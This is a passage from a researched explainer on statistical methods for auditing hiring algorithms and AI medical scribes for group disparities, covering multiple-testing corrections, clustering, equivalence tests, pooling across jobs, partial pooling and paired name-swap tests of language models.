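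Errors in guessed race can also exaggerate a gap. Xin and colleagues compared car insurance prices for Black and White voters, using average prices for each voter's postal area, age and sex. Mixing the groups alone would have shrunk the estimated gap by 36%, but the estimate based on guessed race was 29% too large. The guesses and the prices both depend on where people live, so the errors were related to price. A hiring tool that ignores addresses might not have this problem, though education and work history also vary between neighbourhoods.

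Some organisations use the probabilities directly instead of giving each person a single label. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024), which describes a method for LinkedIn, acknowledges that estimates of disparities can still be biased under certain conditions. Guessing isn't always possible or allowed. Bommasani and colleagues did not have applicants' names, and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that New York's rules prohibit audits from using inferred race, so applicants who don't report theirs are left out of the analysis.

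### Testing hundreds of jobs at once

Bommasani and colleagues had enough data to test 772 positions for adverse impact on Black applicants. Even if none of the tools treated the groups differently, about 39 of the 772 tests (5%) would show a significant gap in one direction or the other. In jobs with few applicants, some of these false alarms would also have an impact ratio below 0.8.

The researchers therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. It sorts the tests by p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. With $m$ tests, the $k$-th smallest p-value has a threshold of $0.05 \times k/m$. The correction finds the largest p-value that is no greater than its threshold, then flags that test and every test ranked before it. On average, no more than about 5% of the flagged results should be false alarms. The correction reduced the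 share of positions flagged for adverse impact on Black applicants from 17.6% to 10.6%.

The correction also makes real gaps harder to detect. If the procedure flags one test in ten, each flagged test must have a p-value of 0.005 or less, which corresponds to a z of about 2.81 instead of 1.96. The chance of detecting the gap in the example job would then fall from about half to one in five. Some of the positions that the correction removed probably had a real gap, but the data can't show which ones.

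Bommasani and colleagues say that the uncorrected results may be equally relevant to enforcement, because the EEOC can choose which employers to investigate. This is reasonable if a complaint draws the agency's attention to one job. If the agency instead searches hundreds of jobs for the largest gap, it needs to account for all the jobs it looked at.

### Rejected applicants and deleted recordings

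Comparing errors instead of selection rates requires knowing who would have done the job well. Suppose a tool rejects 20% of qualified men and 30% of qualified women. The employer can see how the people it hired perform, but it can't see how rejected applicants would have performed, and the files of those wrongly rejected look like the files of those correctly rejected. More applications wouldn't solve this, because the employer wouldn't see how the additional rejected applicants would have performed either. It could find out by hiring some rejected applicants at random, but few employers would want to pay for that.

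Even if the outcomes were known, an audit of errors would usually need more people than a comparison of selection rates. An audit that compares how often a tool recommends qualified applicants from each group can use only the qualified ones. If 40% of applicants are qualified, finding 1,560 qualified people takes 3,900 applicants per group. The size of the difference depends on the rates involved. In Singh and colleagues' example, a model that predicts income, this kind of audit needed about 1.6 times as many people.

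For AI scribes, the recording is the equivalent of the missing outcome. Suppose a scribe omits something important from 10% of one group's notes and 12% of another's. An auditor would need to check about 3,840 notes per group, according to the formula. If each recording lasts 15 minutes, the average in Zolnoori and colleagues' study of home-care visits, listening to both groups' recordings would take more than 1,900 hours.

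This is only possible if the recordings still exist. If a clinic deletes each recording after the doctor signs the note, and starts to suspect a gap a year later, it can't use that year's visits to check. Saved transcripts would help find details the language model left out, but not words the speech recogniser got wrong. The clinic would have to start keeping recordings, with the patients' consent, and count only the visits from then on.

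### Many utterances from a few people

The sample-size formula assumes that each observation is independent of the others. Utterances from the same patient are not, because a patient with a strong accent or a soft voice will cause errors in many of them. The design effect measures how much information is lost as a result. If each speaker contributes $m$ utterances, and the errors in two utterances from the same speaker have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the average is larger than it would be for independent utterances by a factor of

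$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

The 1 in this factor is the utterance's own variance, and the rest comes from its correlation with the speaker's $m-1$ other utterances. Dividing the number of utterances by the factor gives the number of independent utterances that would be equally informative.

Zolnoori and colleagues compared 860 utterances from ten patients, an average of 86 per patient. If $\rho$, the correlation between utterances from the same patient, is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 85 × 0.1 = 9.5, so the 860 utterances carry about as much information as 90 independent ones. If $\rho$ is 0.05, they are equivalent to about 164. Recruiting more patients would help much more than recording the same ten for longer, because with $\rho$ at 0.1, no amount of speech from ten patients can provide more information than 100 independent utterances.

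The value of $\rho$ in this study is unknown, but it could change the conclusions. Zolnoori and colleagues reported p-values of 0.016 and 0.0012 for the racial gaps in Amazon's two recognisers, which correspond to z-values of about 2.4 and 3.2. They describe no adjustment for clustering. If the test treated all utterances as independent and $\rho$ is 0.1, the z-values should fall by about two thirds, to roughly 0.8 and 1.1, and neither gap would be significant. The gaps may well be real, but ten patients are too few to establish them.

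Clustering is probably a much smaller problem in hiring than in clinical notes, since applicants in the pymetrics data submitted only 1.24 applications each on average, while doctors differ a lot in how they edit. If two groups of patients mostly see different doctors, a thousand notes from 20 doctors could provide only as much information as a few hundred independent ones. If every doctor sees patients from both groups, an auditor can compare the two groups' notes within each doctor's practice and avoid much of the problem.

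### What "no significant difference" means

In the same home-care study, Whisper's error rates for Black and White patients did not differ significantly (p = 0.66). In the simulated British consultations, the scribe's errors did not differ significantly between patients with different accents. These results don't establish that the systems treat the groups equally. A high p-value only means that chance could easily explain the observed difference, and in a small study chance can explain even a large one.

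Suppose a tool recommends 25 of 50 applicants from each of two groups. The observed gap is zero and the p-value is 1, the least significant result possible. But the standard error is 10 percentage points, so the data are also compatible with a true gap of almost 20 points in either direction.

Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, recommend an equivalence test instead, which reverses the burden of proof. The auditor first decides how large a disparity is tolerable. The test then assumes that the disparity is at least that large, and the tool passes only if the data provide good evidence against this. With the four-fifths rule as the tolerance, the impact ratio must lie between 0.8 and 1.25, so its logarithm must lie between −0.223 and 0.223. For selection rates, the standard error of the logarithm is approximately

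$$\sqrt{\frac{1-s_A}{n_A s_A} + \frac{1-s_B}{n_B s_B}}$$

The auditor adds and subtracts 1.645 standard errors to get a 90% confidence interval. If the whole interval lies within the tolerance, the tool passes. If the whole interval lies outside, it fails. Otherwise, the verdict is "insufficient information", which does not count as a pass. Huang and Hooker developed their procedure for insurance prices, but the same rule works for hiring:

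| Applicants (A, B) | Recommended (A, B) | Impact ratio | 90% interval | Significant gap? | Equivalence verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 50 | 25, 25 | 1.00 | 0.72 to 1.39 | No | Insufficient information |
| 342, 86 | 199, 40 | 0.80 | 0.65 to 0.98 | No | Insufficient information |
| 400, 400 | 200, 196 | 0.98 | 0.87 to 1.10 | No | Pass |
| 10,000, 10,000 | 6,000, 5,700 | 0.95 | 0.93 to 0.97 | Yes | Pass |
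| 1,000, 1,000 | 600, 400 | 0.67 | 0.62 to 0.72 | Yes | Fail |

The significance test has the same result for the first three rows, but only the third row contains good evidence that the disparity is small. The second row is the illustrated job, with the number of recommendations expected from its selection rates.

The fourth row shows that whether a tool passes depends on the tolerance. The gap is almost certainly real, but it is well within the four-fifths rule. An auditor who considers that rule too lenient can choose a narrower tolerance, but the audit will then need more people. If a tool recommends exactly half of each group, an 80% chance of passing requires about 340 people per group at a tolerance of 0.8 and about 6,500 at 0.95. Huang and Hooker insist that the auditor choose the tolerance before seeing the data, because otherwise a company could pick whichever one its tool passes.

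Intervals also help identify verdicts that could easily change. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) reran fairness audits of the same models with different numerical settings, such as arithmetic precision. Six of the 17 pass-or-fail verdicts whose interval contained the pass mark changed, compared with none of the 43 whose interval excluded it. Equivalence verdicts were less predictable, and some changed in both situations. Some error rates in these audits came from very few people. One comparison by race used 43 hospital visits by 38 patients in one group and 31 visits by 24 patients in the other.

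## How pooled figures hide gaps in single jobs

Suppose a tool screens applicants for two jobs, each with 100 Black and 100 White applicants. For the first job it recommends 70% of the Black applicants and 50% of the White ones, and for the second 30% and 50%. Across both jobs, each group gets 100 recommendations from 200 applications, so the pooled impact ratio is 1. But the impact ratio is 0.71 for White applicants in the first job and 0.6 for Black applicants in the second. Both gaps are statistically significant (z = 2.89), so each job shows adverse impact that the pooled ratio hides. Collecting more applications wouldn't reveal the problem in the pooled figures, because the pooled gap is zero.

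If the tool rejects a Black applicant for the second job, other people's success in the first job doesn't help that applicant. US guidelines therefore assess adverse impact separately for each job.

Pooling can also produce a gap that no single job has. Suppose a tool recommends 80% of applicants from every group for one job and 20% for another. If 80 of 100 White applicants apply for the first job, 80 of 100 Black applicants apply for the second, and the rest of each group apply for the other job, the pooled selection rates are 68% and 32%. The impact ratio is 0.47, although both groups are selected at the same rate within each job.

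### Pymetrics' recommendations, job by job

Researchers at pymetrics had already compared selection rates across all of the company's applications and found no difference that would prompt scrutiny. Bommasani and colleagues got the same result when they pooled all 4.2 million applications. Dividing each group's selection rate by the White rate gives impact ratios of 0.90 for Black, 0.91 for Asian and 0.97 for Hispanic applicants. They then tested positions separately, using the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to limit false alarms:

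| Group | Pooled selection rate | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications sent to them | Missing recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% | 11,513 |
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% | 29,320 |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% | 647 |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% | 1,519 |

The last column counts how many more recommendations the group would have received in those positions if it had been recommended at the same rate as the most-selected group. About 31% of Black applicants and 19% of Asian applicants applied to at least one position with adverse impact against their group. (Stanford HAI's figures of 26% and 15% are shares of applications rather than applicants.) Without the correction, the number of positions with adverse impact would be 136 for Black applicants and 75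 for Asian applicants.

In the 82 positions, Black applicants received about 29 fewer recommendations per 100 applications than the most-selected group. Closing that gap would raise their overall selection rate from 52.5% to about 60%, which is above the White rate. A tenth of the tested positions can therefore account for the entire pooled gap. This calculation slightly overstates their role, because a position is more likely to fail the test if chance has widened its gap.

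The 82 positions also drew a relatively large number of applications. They averaged about 490 each from Black applicants, compared with an average of about 200 across all the tested positions. A gap is easier to detect when a position has more applications, so similar gaps in positions with fewer applications may well have gone unnoticed.

Grouping positions by broad occupation also hides most of the problem. In computing and mathematical jobs, the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.81, just above the 0.8 threshold, although 8 of the 48 positions show adverse impact. Architecture and engineering is the only group with ratios below 0.8. Those ratios are 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants, each based on at most ten positions.

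Bommasani and colleagues recommend that regulators and auditors measure adverse impact for each position, but the official example for New York City's audit law appears to merge all of a vendor's data. The researchers think they undercounted the positions with adverse impact, because most applicants did not report their race and the study excluded positions where fewer than 30 applicants did. An undercount is plausible, but the share of positions with adverse impact could be higher or lower than 10.6%, since the excluded positions may differ from those tested.

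### Cancellation and dilution

The pooled figures in the pymetrics data probably look acceptable mainly because they combine large gaps in some positions with small gaps in many others. Stanford HAI explains them with a hypothetical tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs, so that the two patterns cancel out. This can happen, but large gaps in the opposite direction were rare in the pymetrics data, where only four positions had adverse impact against White applicants.

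Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) report a clearer case of cancellation in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*. They sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest US companies, with randomly assigned names that suggested the applicant's race and sex. On average, companies contacted men and women equally often, but some favoured men and others women. Clothing retailers, for example, favoured women by an estimated 6.1 percentage points. Across companies, the gap had a standard deviation of 2.7 points, after subtracting the variation due to chance. On race, companies differed almost entirely in how much they disadvantaged applicants with Black names, and the average disadvantage was 2.1 points.

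Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, reports another case, at Barcelona's public employment agency, where staff search a commercial platform for candidates and draw up shortlists for employers. Her audit covered about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy between 2017 and 2022. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not significant. Women were shortlisted at 1.01 times the rate of men in low-salary jobs but 0.79 times in mid-salary jobs, and at 1.03 times the rate of men in part-time jobs but 0.76 times in full-time jobs.

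The contrast is imperfect because the reassuring figure is for hiring and the others are for shortlisting. Women also trailed men in shortlisting overall, by about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 and 1.3 in 2022, so an audit of shortlisting would have found a gap without separating the results by job. The data did not include candidates' qualifications, and Galdón-Clavell could not separate the platform's effect from the choices of staff, who could filter candidates by sex and age.

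### Rejection by every employer

A person who applies to several employers may not know that the same vendor screens for all of them. If the vendor's models tend to give an applicant the same result, someone rejected by one employer is more likely to be rejected by the next. No single employer could see this in its own records, but pymetrics' records can be used to track each applicant across employers.

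Bommasani and colleagues compared the share of applicants whom every position rejected with the share they would expect if each position decided independently. For an applicant to $k$ positions with selection rates $s_1, \dots, s_k$, the probability of rejection by all of them would be

$$(1-s_1)(1-s_2)\cdots(1-s_k)$$

and the baseline is the average of this over all applicants who sent $k$ applications. If every position rejected 41.8% of applicants, the average in the data, then 3% of people who applied to four positions would fail at all four (0.418 to the power of 4). The observed figure was 10%. The published baseline uses each position's own rate, so it won't match this 3% exactly, but the observed rate was above it for every number of applications.

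Among the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, the observed rate was 4%, or about 21 people, while the same rough calculation gives less than 0.02%. The result for four applications is much more reliable because it comes from 35,712 people.

Part of the excess comes from how applicants were scored. Employers sometimes shared a model, which gives an applicant the same score at each of them, though few people applied to two employers that shared one. More often, the models were different but used the same stored gameplay, and models that give similar weights to the same data make similar decisions.

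But independent employers could also make the same decisions if some applicants are weaker than others. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of applicants' quality, so they turned to data from Kline and colleagues, in which the rate of rejection by every employer matched the baseline (p = 0.69). Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess in the pymetrics data may be distinctive to screening by a single vendor.

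This comparison is weaker than it seems. Kline and colleagues designed their fictitious résumés to be equally appealing, so employers had no generally weak applicants to agree about. Real applicants vary far more, so some correlation between employers' decisions would be normal even without shared software. Bommasani and colleagues also had to count résumés with the same name and a few other matching traits as one applicant, even if the addresses differed. A fairer test would follow real people who applied to employers with different vendors.

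To test whether applying more widely would help, the researchers had pymetrics run 495 of its models on 939 randomly chosen applicants. Every applicant received at least 52 recommendations. But people don't apply for every kind of job. When the simulation limited applicants to jobs linked by shared applicants to those they had actually applied for, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of rejection everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if each rejection were independent of the others.

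Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that people who worry about shared hiring algorithms confuse rejection with joblessness. Suppose two firms each have one vacancy and rank three candidates in the same order. The first firm hires the top candidate, the second hires the runner-up, and one person is left without a job. The same would be true if the firms ranked the candidates differently. A shared algorithm excludes more people only if firms hire everyone above a fixed score, in which case the number of jobs would depend on the algorithm.

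Pymetrics does use a fixed cutoff, but passing it only gets an applicant considered by a recruiter. The argument therefore undermines any claim that a dominant vendor raises total unemployment. The harm may still be greater, because a shared algorithm can leave the same people without work for longer, and long unemployment damages health and future prospects. Hedden and Raghavan accept that different people may lose out, but they doubt that a shared algorithm is generally more likely to exclude a whole racial group. They also point out that one algorithm may be easier to check for bias than many. The pymetrics study supports this, although the vendor chose to provide its data.

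Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings will discourage other vendors from giving researchers access, and recommend that legislators consider requiring it. They also want government agencies to monitor how many employers depend on the same vendor and to look for repeated rejection across employers. The reports that the EEOC now collects from employers can't show repeated rejection because they contain only anonymous totals.

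### Partial pooling

An auditor who pools all jobs can miss gaps that run in opposite directions and cancel out, but one who tests each job separately may have too few people in each to detect a gap. In the earlier example of a job with 86 Black applicants, a test would detect a gap of 11.7 percentage points only about half the time. Partial pooling is a compromise that uses a hierarchical model to estimate each job's gap from both that job's data and the average across all jobs. The less data a job has, the more its estimate relies on the average.

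In the simplest version, the estimate for job $j$ is

$$\tilde{g}_j = w_j\,\hat{g}_j + (1-w_j)\,\bar{g}, \qquad w_j = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma_j^2}$$

where $\hat{g}_j$ is the gap observed in the job, $\bar{g}$ is the average gap across jobs, $\sigma_j$ is the standard error of the observed gap, and $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the true gaps. The auditor can't observe $\tau$ but can estimate it. If the observed gaps have a standard deviation of 7.8 points and each has a standard error of 6, then $\tau^2$ is about 61 − 36 = 25, and $\tau$ is 5 points. The rest of the variation is chance.

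Suppose the average gap is 6 points in favour of White applicants:

| Job | Observed gap | Standard error | Weight on the job's own data | Partially pooled gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 18 | 6 | 0.41 | 10.9 |
| Ten times as many applicants | 18 | 1.9 | 0.87 | 16.5 |
| Small, favours Black applicants | −4 | 6 | 0.41 | 1.9 |

The first two jobs have the same observed gap, but the estimate for the small job moves much closer to the average because a gap of 18 there could more easily be due to chance. In the third row, the estimate changes sign. This is sensible if most jobs favour White applicants and the data on this one are weak. But if the job really does favour Black applicants, partial pooling has hidden the kind of reversal the auditor was looking for.

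*Shrink Responsibly* (Hull and Kolesár, 2026) estimates that, in its data on schools' effects on test scores, partial pooling reduced the average squared error by 24% for elementary schools and 55% for middle schools. But partial pooling makes the estimate worse for true outliers, those further from the average than $\tau\sqrt{2+\sigma_j^2/\tau^2}$. For the small jobs in the table, this distance is 9.3 points, so partial pooling would tend to give worse estimates for those with a true gap above 15.3 points or below −3.3, which may include the jobs an auditor most wants to find.

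The simple formula also assumes that the size of a job's gap is unrelated to how precisely the auditor can measure it. This assumption could easily fail in hiring. If an employer has few Black staff, its jobs may attract few Black applicants, and a model trained to imitate those staff may also have a larger gap. The method would then pull the estimates towards the average most strongly for the jobs with the largest gaps. Hull and Kolesár describe ways to allow for this relationship, but the auditor has to check for it first.

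Whether to use partial pooling also depends on the question. An agency that can investigate 20 of several hundred employers will choose better with partially pooled estimates. A court deciding about one employer needs an estimate from that employer's own data, and Hull and Kolesár say borrowing from others is unnecessary when only one unit matters.

Kline and colleagues used partial pooling to estimate each company's racial gap. The simple formula assumes a bell curve, but they used a distribution estimated from the data, in which most companies have small gaps and a few have very large ones. This pulls the estimates for extreme companies less towards the average. Estimates from the first three waves of applications had a correlation of 0.7 with the companies' underlying gaps in the last two waves, so they captured differences between companies that persisted over time. With a separate procedure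 that limits false alarms to 5%, they identified 23 companies that discriminated against Black applicants.

The same approach can help with small intersecting groups. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) presents a regression that was considerably more accurate than calculating each group's result separately, especially for the smallest groups. *SureMap* (2024) extends the idea to several evaluations at once, which would suit a vendor with many clients. But borrowed data can give false confidence. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) describes how one such method produces biased but very precise estimates when its assumptions are wrong. *Counterfactual fairness for small subgroups* (2023), which covers medical risk models, includes the caveat that some groups remain too small for a useful estimate.

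### One error rate for many clinics

Suppose an AI scribe has a word error rate of 8% across a chain of clinics. If 90% of the speech comes from patients with a mainstream accent, and their error rate is 7%, the rate for the other patients is 17%. The 17% is also an average. If a quarter of the other patients' speech comes from one clinic with badly placed microphones, their error rate could be 35% there and 11% elsewhere.

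Gaps can also reverse between sets of recordings. *Measuring Fairness in Large Audio Language Models via Semantic-Aware Bias Estimation* (Liu, 2026) tested the audio model Qwen2-Audio on two sets of audiobook recordings. The word error rate was 3.2% for men and 4.5% for women in the first set, and 6.9% for men and 5.9% for women in the second. The simple averages across the two sets are almost equal, at 5.1% for men and 5.2% for women, so a pooled figure would hide both gaps.

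In this case the pooled figure may be right. The sets contain only 40 and 33 speakers, so a few difficult voices could produce either gap. Liu used a mixed-effects regression, a method that *Model-Based Approach for Measuring the Fairness in ASR* (2021) had applied to speech recognition. The regression estimates each speaker's tendency to cause errors and partially pools these estimates across speakers. With this adjustment, the ratio of men's to women's errors was 0.78 in the first set, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 1.01, and 1.13 in the second, with an interval from 0.88 to 1.45. Neither gap remained significant. Adjusting for what the speakers were reading moved both ratios closer to 1.

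A chain of clinics could extend this model. If $p$ is the probability that the scribe drops or replaces a given word, then

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \mu_a + u_c + v_{a,c} + r_i$$

Here $\mu_a$ is the average level for accent $a$, $u_c$ is the clinic's effect on all patients' errors, and $r_i$ is the individual patient's effect. The term $v_{a,c}$ measures whether an accent causes more errors at one clinic than its overall average suggests, a difference that a single error rate hides. The model partially pools all the terms except $\mu_a$. Inserted words need a separate equation, because a transcript can contain any number of them.

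The estimates of $v_{a,c}$ have the same weakness as those for small jobs. If a clinic has three patients with a particular accent, the model will estimate that the scribe handles them about as well there as in other clinics. But the vendor may have set up and tested the scribe at that clinic without any speakers with that accent, and those three patients could be the ones the scribe serves worst. Only more recordings from that clinic, checked by a person, would show whether they are.

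## Paired tests that change only the sign of group membership

An employer with 86 Black applicants can't recruit more for an audit, but an auditor can make up cases. A paired test submits the same case twice, changing only the sign of group membership, such as the name on a résumé, and compares the outputs. It usually needs far fewer cases than a comparison of real applicants. However, it measures only the effect of the sign the auditor changed, so a tool can pass and still show adverse impact.

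This kind of test works better on software than on people. A recruiter would notice the same résumé under two names, but a screening tool normally scores each file independently. If the tool is also deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output, one pair is enough to show whether the name changed the result in a particular case. If the bank resubmitted the rejected woman's file with a man's name and it passed, the name made the difference.

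A vendor can run the test before selling the tool, because the test doesn't require anyone to apply for a job or see a doctor. An outsider needs only permission to submit cases and read the results. Fox and colleagues tested their three scribes this way, without real patients.

### Making the pairs

For a chat model that screens résumés, the procedure is:

1. Collect résumés for one job, preferably real ones, and remove details that would contradict a new identity.
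2. Make two versions of each résumé that differ only in the name or in a stated trait.
3. Ask the model, in a separate request, which group each applicant seems to belong to. If it misses the sign, equal scores mean nothing.
4. Submit each version on its own, with the employer's real prompt and cutoff.
5. Count the pairs in which only one version passes, separately for each direction.

The second step is easy to get wrong. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an existing set of test cases in which 60-year-old military recruits were called "young", "older" or "elderly" depending on their race and gender. Typing errors also varied between groups. Filling in a fixed template avoids both problems.

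Even a harmless edit can change a borderline decision, so an auditor also needs control edits. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of emergency triage, replaced some names with others from the same group, such as Keisha with Aaliyah. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) replaced random words in the same part of the text, 20 times per case. If these edits change as many decisions as changing race does, the decisions that changed with race are not evidence of racial bias.

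An AI scribe first transcribes speech and then writes a note, so an auditor needs a paired test for each stage. To test the speech recogniser, the auditor has two voices read the same script, as Draper and colleagues did with accents. To test the language model, the auditor keeps the transcript the same, changes only the patient's identity and checks whether both notes include details such as chest tightness that is worse in the cold. Some cases don't allow a swap, so *EQUITRIAGE* excluded 22, including pregnancies and prostate complaints, from its gender comparison.

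Dialect is harder to swap than accent because it also changes grammar and vocabulary. In *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) examined a popular dataset that pairs tweets in African American English with "translations" into standard American English. The translators had made the tweets more formal, and in over 10% of pairs the original contained more swear words. A model that responds worse to swearing would appear biased against the dialect. Harvey and colleagues instead generated new pairs from documented features of each dialect, and found that Amazon's shopping chatbot gave worse answers to prompts in minoritised dialects.

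### Why fewer cases are enough

Suppose an auditor submits 1,200 résumés, each once with a man's name and once with a woman's:

| | Woman's version recommended | Woman's version rejected |
|---|---|---|
| **Man's version recommended** | 564 | 48 |
| **Man's version rejected** | 24 | 564 |

The swap changes 6% of decisions, 4% against women and 2% in their favour. Men are selected 51% of the time and women 49%, a net gap of two percentage points.

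McNemar's test, the standard test for matched pairs, ignores the 1,128 pairs with equal outcomes. If the name made no difference on average, each of the 72 flips would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. With $b$ flips in one direction and $c$ in the other, the difference between them would typically vary by $\sqrt{b+c}$, so

$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}} = \frac{48-24}{\sqrt{72}} \approx 2.83$$

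This is well above 1.96. If the same selection rates came from 1,200 men and 1,200 unrelated women, z would be 0.98, because the applicants would also differ in experience, grades and other characteristics. In a paired test, those differences cancel within each pair.

To plan a test, let $\psi$ be the share of pairs that flip and $\delta$ the net gap. The number of pairs needed is

$$n = \frac{\left(z_{1-\alpha/2}\sqrt{\psi} + z_{1-\beta}\sqrt{\psi-\delta^2}\right)^2}{\delta^2}$$

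With $\psi$ at 0.06, $\delta$ at 0.02 and the usual 80% power, $n$ is about 1,175 pairs, or 2,350 scores. Detecting the same difference between unpaired groups, with selection rates of 51% and 49%, would take about 9,800 people in each group.

The gain depends on how often the swap flips a decision. If 2% of pairs flipped, all against women, 390 pairs would be enough to detect the same two-point gap. If 20% flipped, 11% against women and 9% in their favor, the test would need about 3,920 pairs.

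Gao and colleagues used McNemar's test in their audit of chat models. For GPT-3.5-turbo, 5.8% of pairs flipped, close to the rate in the example, with 953 favouring the White name and 443 the Black name, which gives a z of 13.6. The number of flips alone would have been a misleading measure of bias. GPT-oss-120b flipped on 2,803 pairs, but they split almost evenly, 1,382 to 1,421. Gemma-4-31B flipped on only 547, but 354 of those favoured the Black name, a split that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

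McNemar's test assumes that the pairs are independent. Gao and colleagues made four pairs for each job posting, so they repeated the analysis with postings as the unit. Every result that had been significant at the 0.1% level remained significant at that level.

### When the same input gives different outputs

Many chat models choose each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. The result can therefore flip between the two versions in a pair even if the name has no effect.

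Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, measured how often a model changes its decision on an identical case. They wrote 16 emergency cases and ran each one through a model ten times, asking it to decide on matters such as intensive care and opioids. Its decisions differed in 8.7% of pairs of runs on the same case. The rate was 2.2% for intensive care and 17.9% for whether to be cautious about controlled drugs, a question for which the prompt gave no criteria. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

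An auditor might subtract this rate from the rate of flips after a swap and call the remainder bias, but that would seriously understate the effect. If a model recommends version A of a résumé with probability $p_A$ and version B with probability $p_B$, the probability of a flip is

$$p_A(1-p_B) + p_B(1-p_A) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[2p_A(1-p_A) + 2p_B(1-p_B)\right] + (p_A-p_B)^2$$

The bracket contains the two rates at which the model's decision would change between identical reruns, one for each version. Bias adds only the square of the difference between the two probabilities of a recommendation. Suppose the model recommends the woman's version 50% of the time and the man's 60% of the time. Swapping the versions changes 50% of decisions, and so does rerunning the woman's version unchanged. Comparing those two 50% rates would suggest no bias, although the man's chance of a recommendation is ten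 percentage points higher.

The direction of the flips still reveals the bias, since 30% favour the man and 20% the woman. Bellibatlu and colleagues show that McNemar's test remains valid with one run per version when the question is about the average gap across many independent cases. Random flips make the test less sensitive, as in the example with 20% flips. To find out whether the name affected one applicant, the auditor has to run both versions repeatedly and compare how often each passes. Repetition also helps if a model favours women for some jobs and men for others, because the average gap could then be zero.

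Setting the temperature to 0 removes most of the randomness, but not always all of it. At that setting, three of the four models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on their own machines gave the same decision every time, while one accessed through a vendor's servers still varied. Taking the majority decision from five runs removed 39% of the disagreement in their main model. An audit should use the same settings as the employer or clinic, since results at temperature 0 may not apply to a tool that runs at a higher temperature.

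### Eight versions of 801 teachers

In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues ran a paired test on real applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district. They obtained the applications through a public records request and used the 801 that had both a résumé and a recorded interview. They made eight versions of each, one for every combination of four races and two genders, by changing names, titles and pronouns. Every version also listed one of three similar Texas universities, chosen at random so that the university wouldn't hint at the applicant's race.

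Gaebler and colleagues gave the job description, résumé and interview transcript to eight models available in April 2024, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, and asked for a hiring recommendation on a scale from 1 to 5. When they asked the models to identify the applicants' race and gender, in most cases the answers matched the intended group more than 90% of the time.

The models rated women moderately higher than men. They also generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than White ones, though the gaps were smaller for Mistral's models. Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models* describes a later version with 11 models, in which the differences were often only a few percentage points.

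The district is racially diverse, so a model might have favoured applicants who resembled its pupils. Gaebler and colleagues tested this with GPT-3.5 by replacing the district with a mostly White one in West Virginia, and the gaps remained. They also remained when the researchers reworded the prompt, left out the interviews or told the model to follow EEOC guidelines. The published version, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), suggests that post-training caused the gaps but does not test this.

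They also calculated ordinary impact ratios from GPT-3.5's scores for the 801 real applicants. If only a score of 5 counted as a recommendation, the model favoured Black over White applicants. If a 4 was enough, it favoured White applicants, and if a 3 was enough, the groups were nearly equal. All these ratios were imprecise, and differences in qualifications could have explained them. The paired test avoids both problems, because every applicant appears in every group.

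### Rescoring one decision at a time

A paired test can also examine decisions that a tool has already made. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, takes each applicant's record, sets the protected traits and their close proxies to the values of the advantaged group, and has the tool score it again. The difference between the two scores measures how much those inputs helped or hurt that person. If the second score falls on the other side of the cutoff, those inputs determined the outcome.

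Barach did not have access to a commercial applicant tracking system. His main test used a simple statistical model trained on US census records to predict who earns over $50,000, and he treated a prediction of "yes" as a recommendation. The model's inputs included sex, race and age. Of 14,653 decisions, 8.0% flipped, but only 0.90% changed from rejection to recommendation. Most flips were therefore from recommendation to rejection, among people whose own traits had helped them. Age may explain many of these, since older people tend to earn more and Barach treated those over 40 as a protected group.

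In Barach's main result, the size of the score difference identifies flipped decisions with an AUC of 0.963, compared with 0.672 for group membership. (The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen flipped decision ranks above a randomly chosen unflipped one.) The high AUC is less impressive than it sounds, because the same two scores already show exactly which decisions flipped. Barach also reports that reviewing the 5% of decisions with the largest differences finds 55% of the wrongly rejected people, compared with 6% when reviewers select by group. But a reviewer could find all of them by opening only the 0.90% of files, about 130, in which a rejection became a recommendation.

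Rescoring is useful because it gives the employer a list of applicants to reconsider, which an impact ratio can't provide. The list reflects only the inputs the auditor thought to change.

### The same patient with another identity

Few paired tests have examined AI-written clinical text. Rickman's comparison of care summaries for men and women is the clearest example. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes another, in which researchers gave ChatGPT each of 100 encounters with HIV patients four times, changing only the patient's race or ethnicity. They compared the resulting texts on sentiment, subjectivity and reading ease.

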